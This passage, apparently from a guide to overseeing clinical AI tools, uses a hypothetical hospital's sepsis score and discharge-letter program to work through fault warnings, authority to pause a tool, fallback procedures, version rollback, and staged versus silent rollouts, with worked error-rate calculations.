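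If each of twenty tool owners has a 90% chance of seeing a warning the day it is sent, the chance that all of them see it that day is only about 12% (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Owners should confirm that they have read the warning, and someone should call anyone who doesn't.

Other hospitals may need the warning too, and the vendor can pass it on. Joyce and colleagues also describe user groups and networks in which health systems share what they learn. They suggest legally protecting organizations that report AI safety problems, since a hospital may keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit.

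### Authority to pause, and something to fall back on

A ward that finds a dangerous fault should be able to stop using the tool without asking a committee. Stopping it in all twenty departments is a bigger decision, but someone must be able to make it at any hour the tool is running. Joyce and colleagues recommend planning before launch how to pause a tool and what staff will do without it.

Limits set in advance make the decision easier. In the proposal for hospital documentation, reviewers sample finished records and mark each factual statement as supported, unsupported or indeterminate. If the share of unsupported statements exceeds a limit, the hospital reviews the settings, narrows the tool's use or pauses it.

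Eastmere doesn't need to be certain of a fault before pausing the sepsis score. Suppose doctors treat 20 septic patients late each month when the score works, 40 when it is faulty because staff trust a low number, and 24 when nurses use a paper checklist instead. If *p* is the chance that the score is faulty, keeping it leads to an average of 20 + 20*p* late treatments a month, and pausing it leads to 24. Pausing is better if *p* is more than 20%.

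A better fallback lowers that threshold. If nurses practiced with the checklist and late treatments fell from 24 to 22, pausing the score would make sense at a suspicion of just over 10%. Practice matters because people can lose skills they no longer use. The documentation proposal recommends that reviewers regularly do some of their work without AI, so that a hospital notices if they are losing the ability to judge a record themselves.

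Returning to the previous version is often the quickest fallback. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals approve and test every model update, and remain able to suspend the system or restore the older version. Restoring the older version works only if the update caused the fault. It would not help with the lactate problem, because the sepsis program itself had not changed.

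### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a few departments receive an update before the rest. This is meant to limit how many patients a fault affects before someone detects it, but staging alone doesn't guarantee that.

Suppose Eastmere's letter program drafts 3,000 discharge letters a month, 150 in each of twenty departments, and reviewers check 40 per department. An update doubles the rate of serious errors from 2% to 4%. Reviewers would need to check about 391 letters to detect the increase.

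| Rollout | Letters checked per month | Time to detection | Letters drafted by then | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty departments at once | 800 of 3,000 | 2 weeks | about 1,470 | 29 |
| Two departments first, usual checks | 80 of 300 | almost 5 months | about 1,470 | 29 |
| Two departments first, every letter checked | 300 of 300 | about 6 weeks | 391 | 8 |

With the usual checks, staging spreads the same number of errors over a longer time. It reduces the number of errors only if the reviewers check a larger share of the letters in the first two departments. This takes no more work in total, because they need to check 391 letters either way. If they check the letters before sending them, they can also correct most of the errors.

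Staging helps more when the delay doesn't depend on the number of cases. Suppose reviewers check results only at the end of the month, and an update leaves a drug off one letter in five. They would notice such a large change at the first check under either plan. By then, a simultaneous rollout would have produced about 600 faulty letters, and a rollout to two departments about 60.

Delaying an update can also do harm, because most updates are probably meant to improve the program. If this one had cut the error rate from 2% to 1%, holding it back from eighteen departments for six weeks would have caused about 35 avoidable errors. An urgent repair for a known fault should therefore usually go to everyone at once, with the old version ready in case the repair makes things worse.

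The first departments to get an update also need to resemble the others. If the update works badly with cardiology's letter template, two surgical departments won't discover the problem, so reviewers have to keep checking closely as each new group joins.

Eastmere could instead run the new version silently, having it draft letters that nobody sends while the old version stays in use. No patient depends on the new drafts, and all twenty departments can take part from the first day. El Arab and colleagues describe a study by Kwong and colleagues in which a model performed much worse in its first silent trial on new patients than it had on old records. A silent trial can't show how people respond to the output, such as whether doctors stop checking the drafts, so it would make sense to follow it with a staged rollout.

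Eastmere can't do any of this if the vendor updates an online program for all its customers overnight. The contract could let the hospital keep the old version for a few weeks. Or the vendor could release each update to a few hospitals first, though it would need their error counts before updating the next group.
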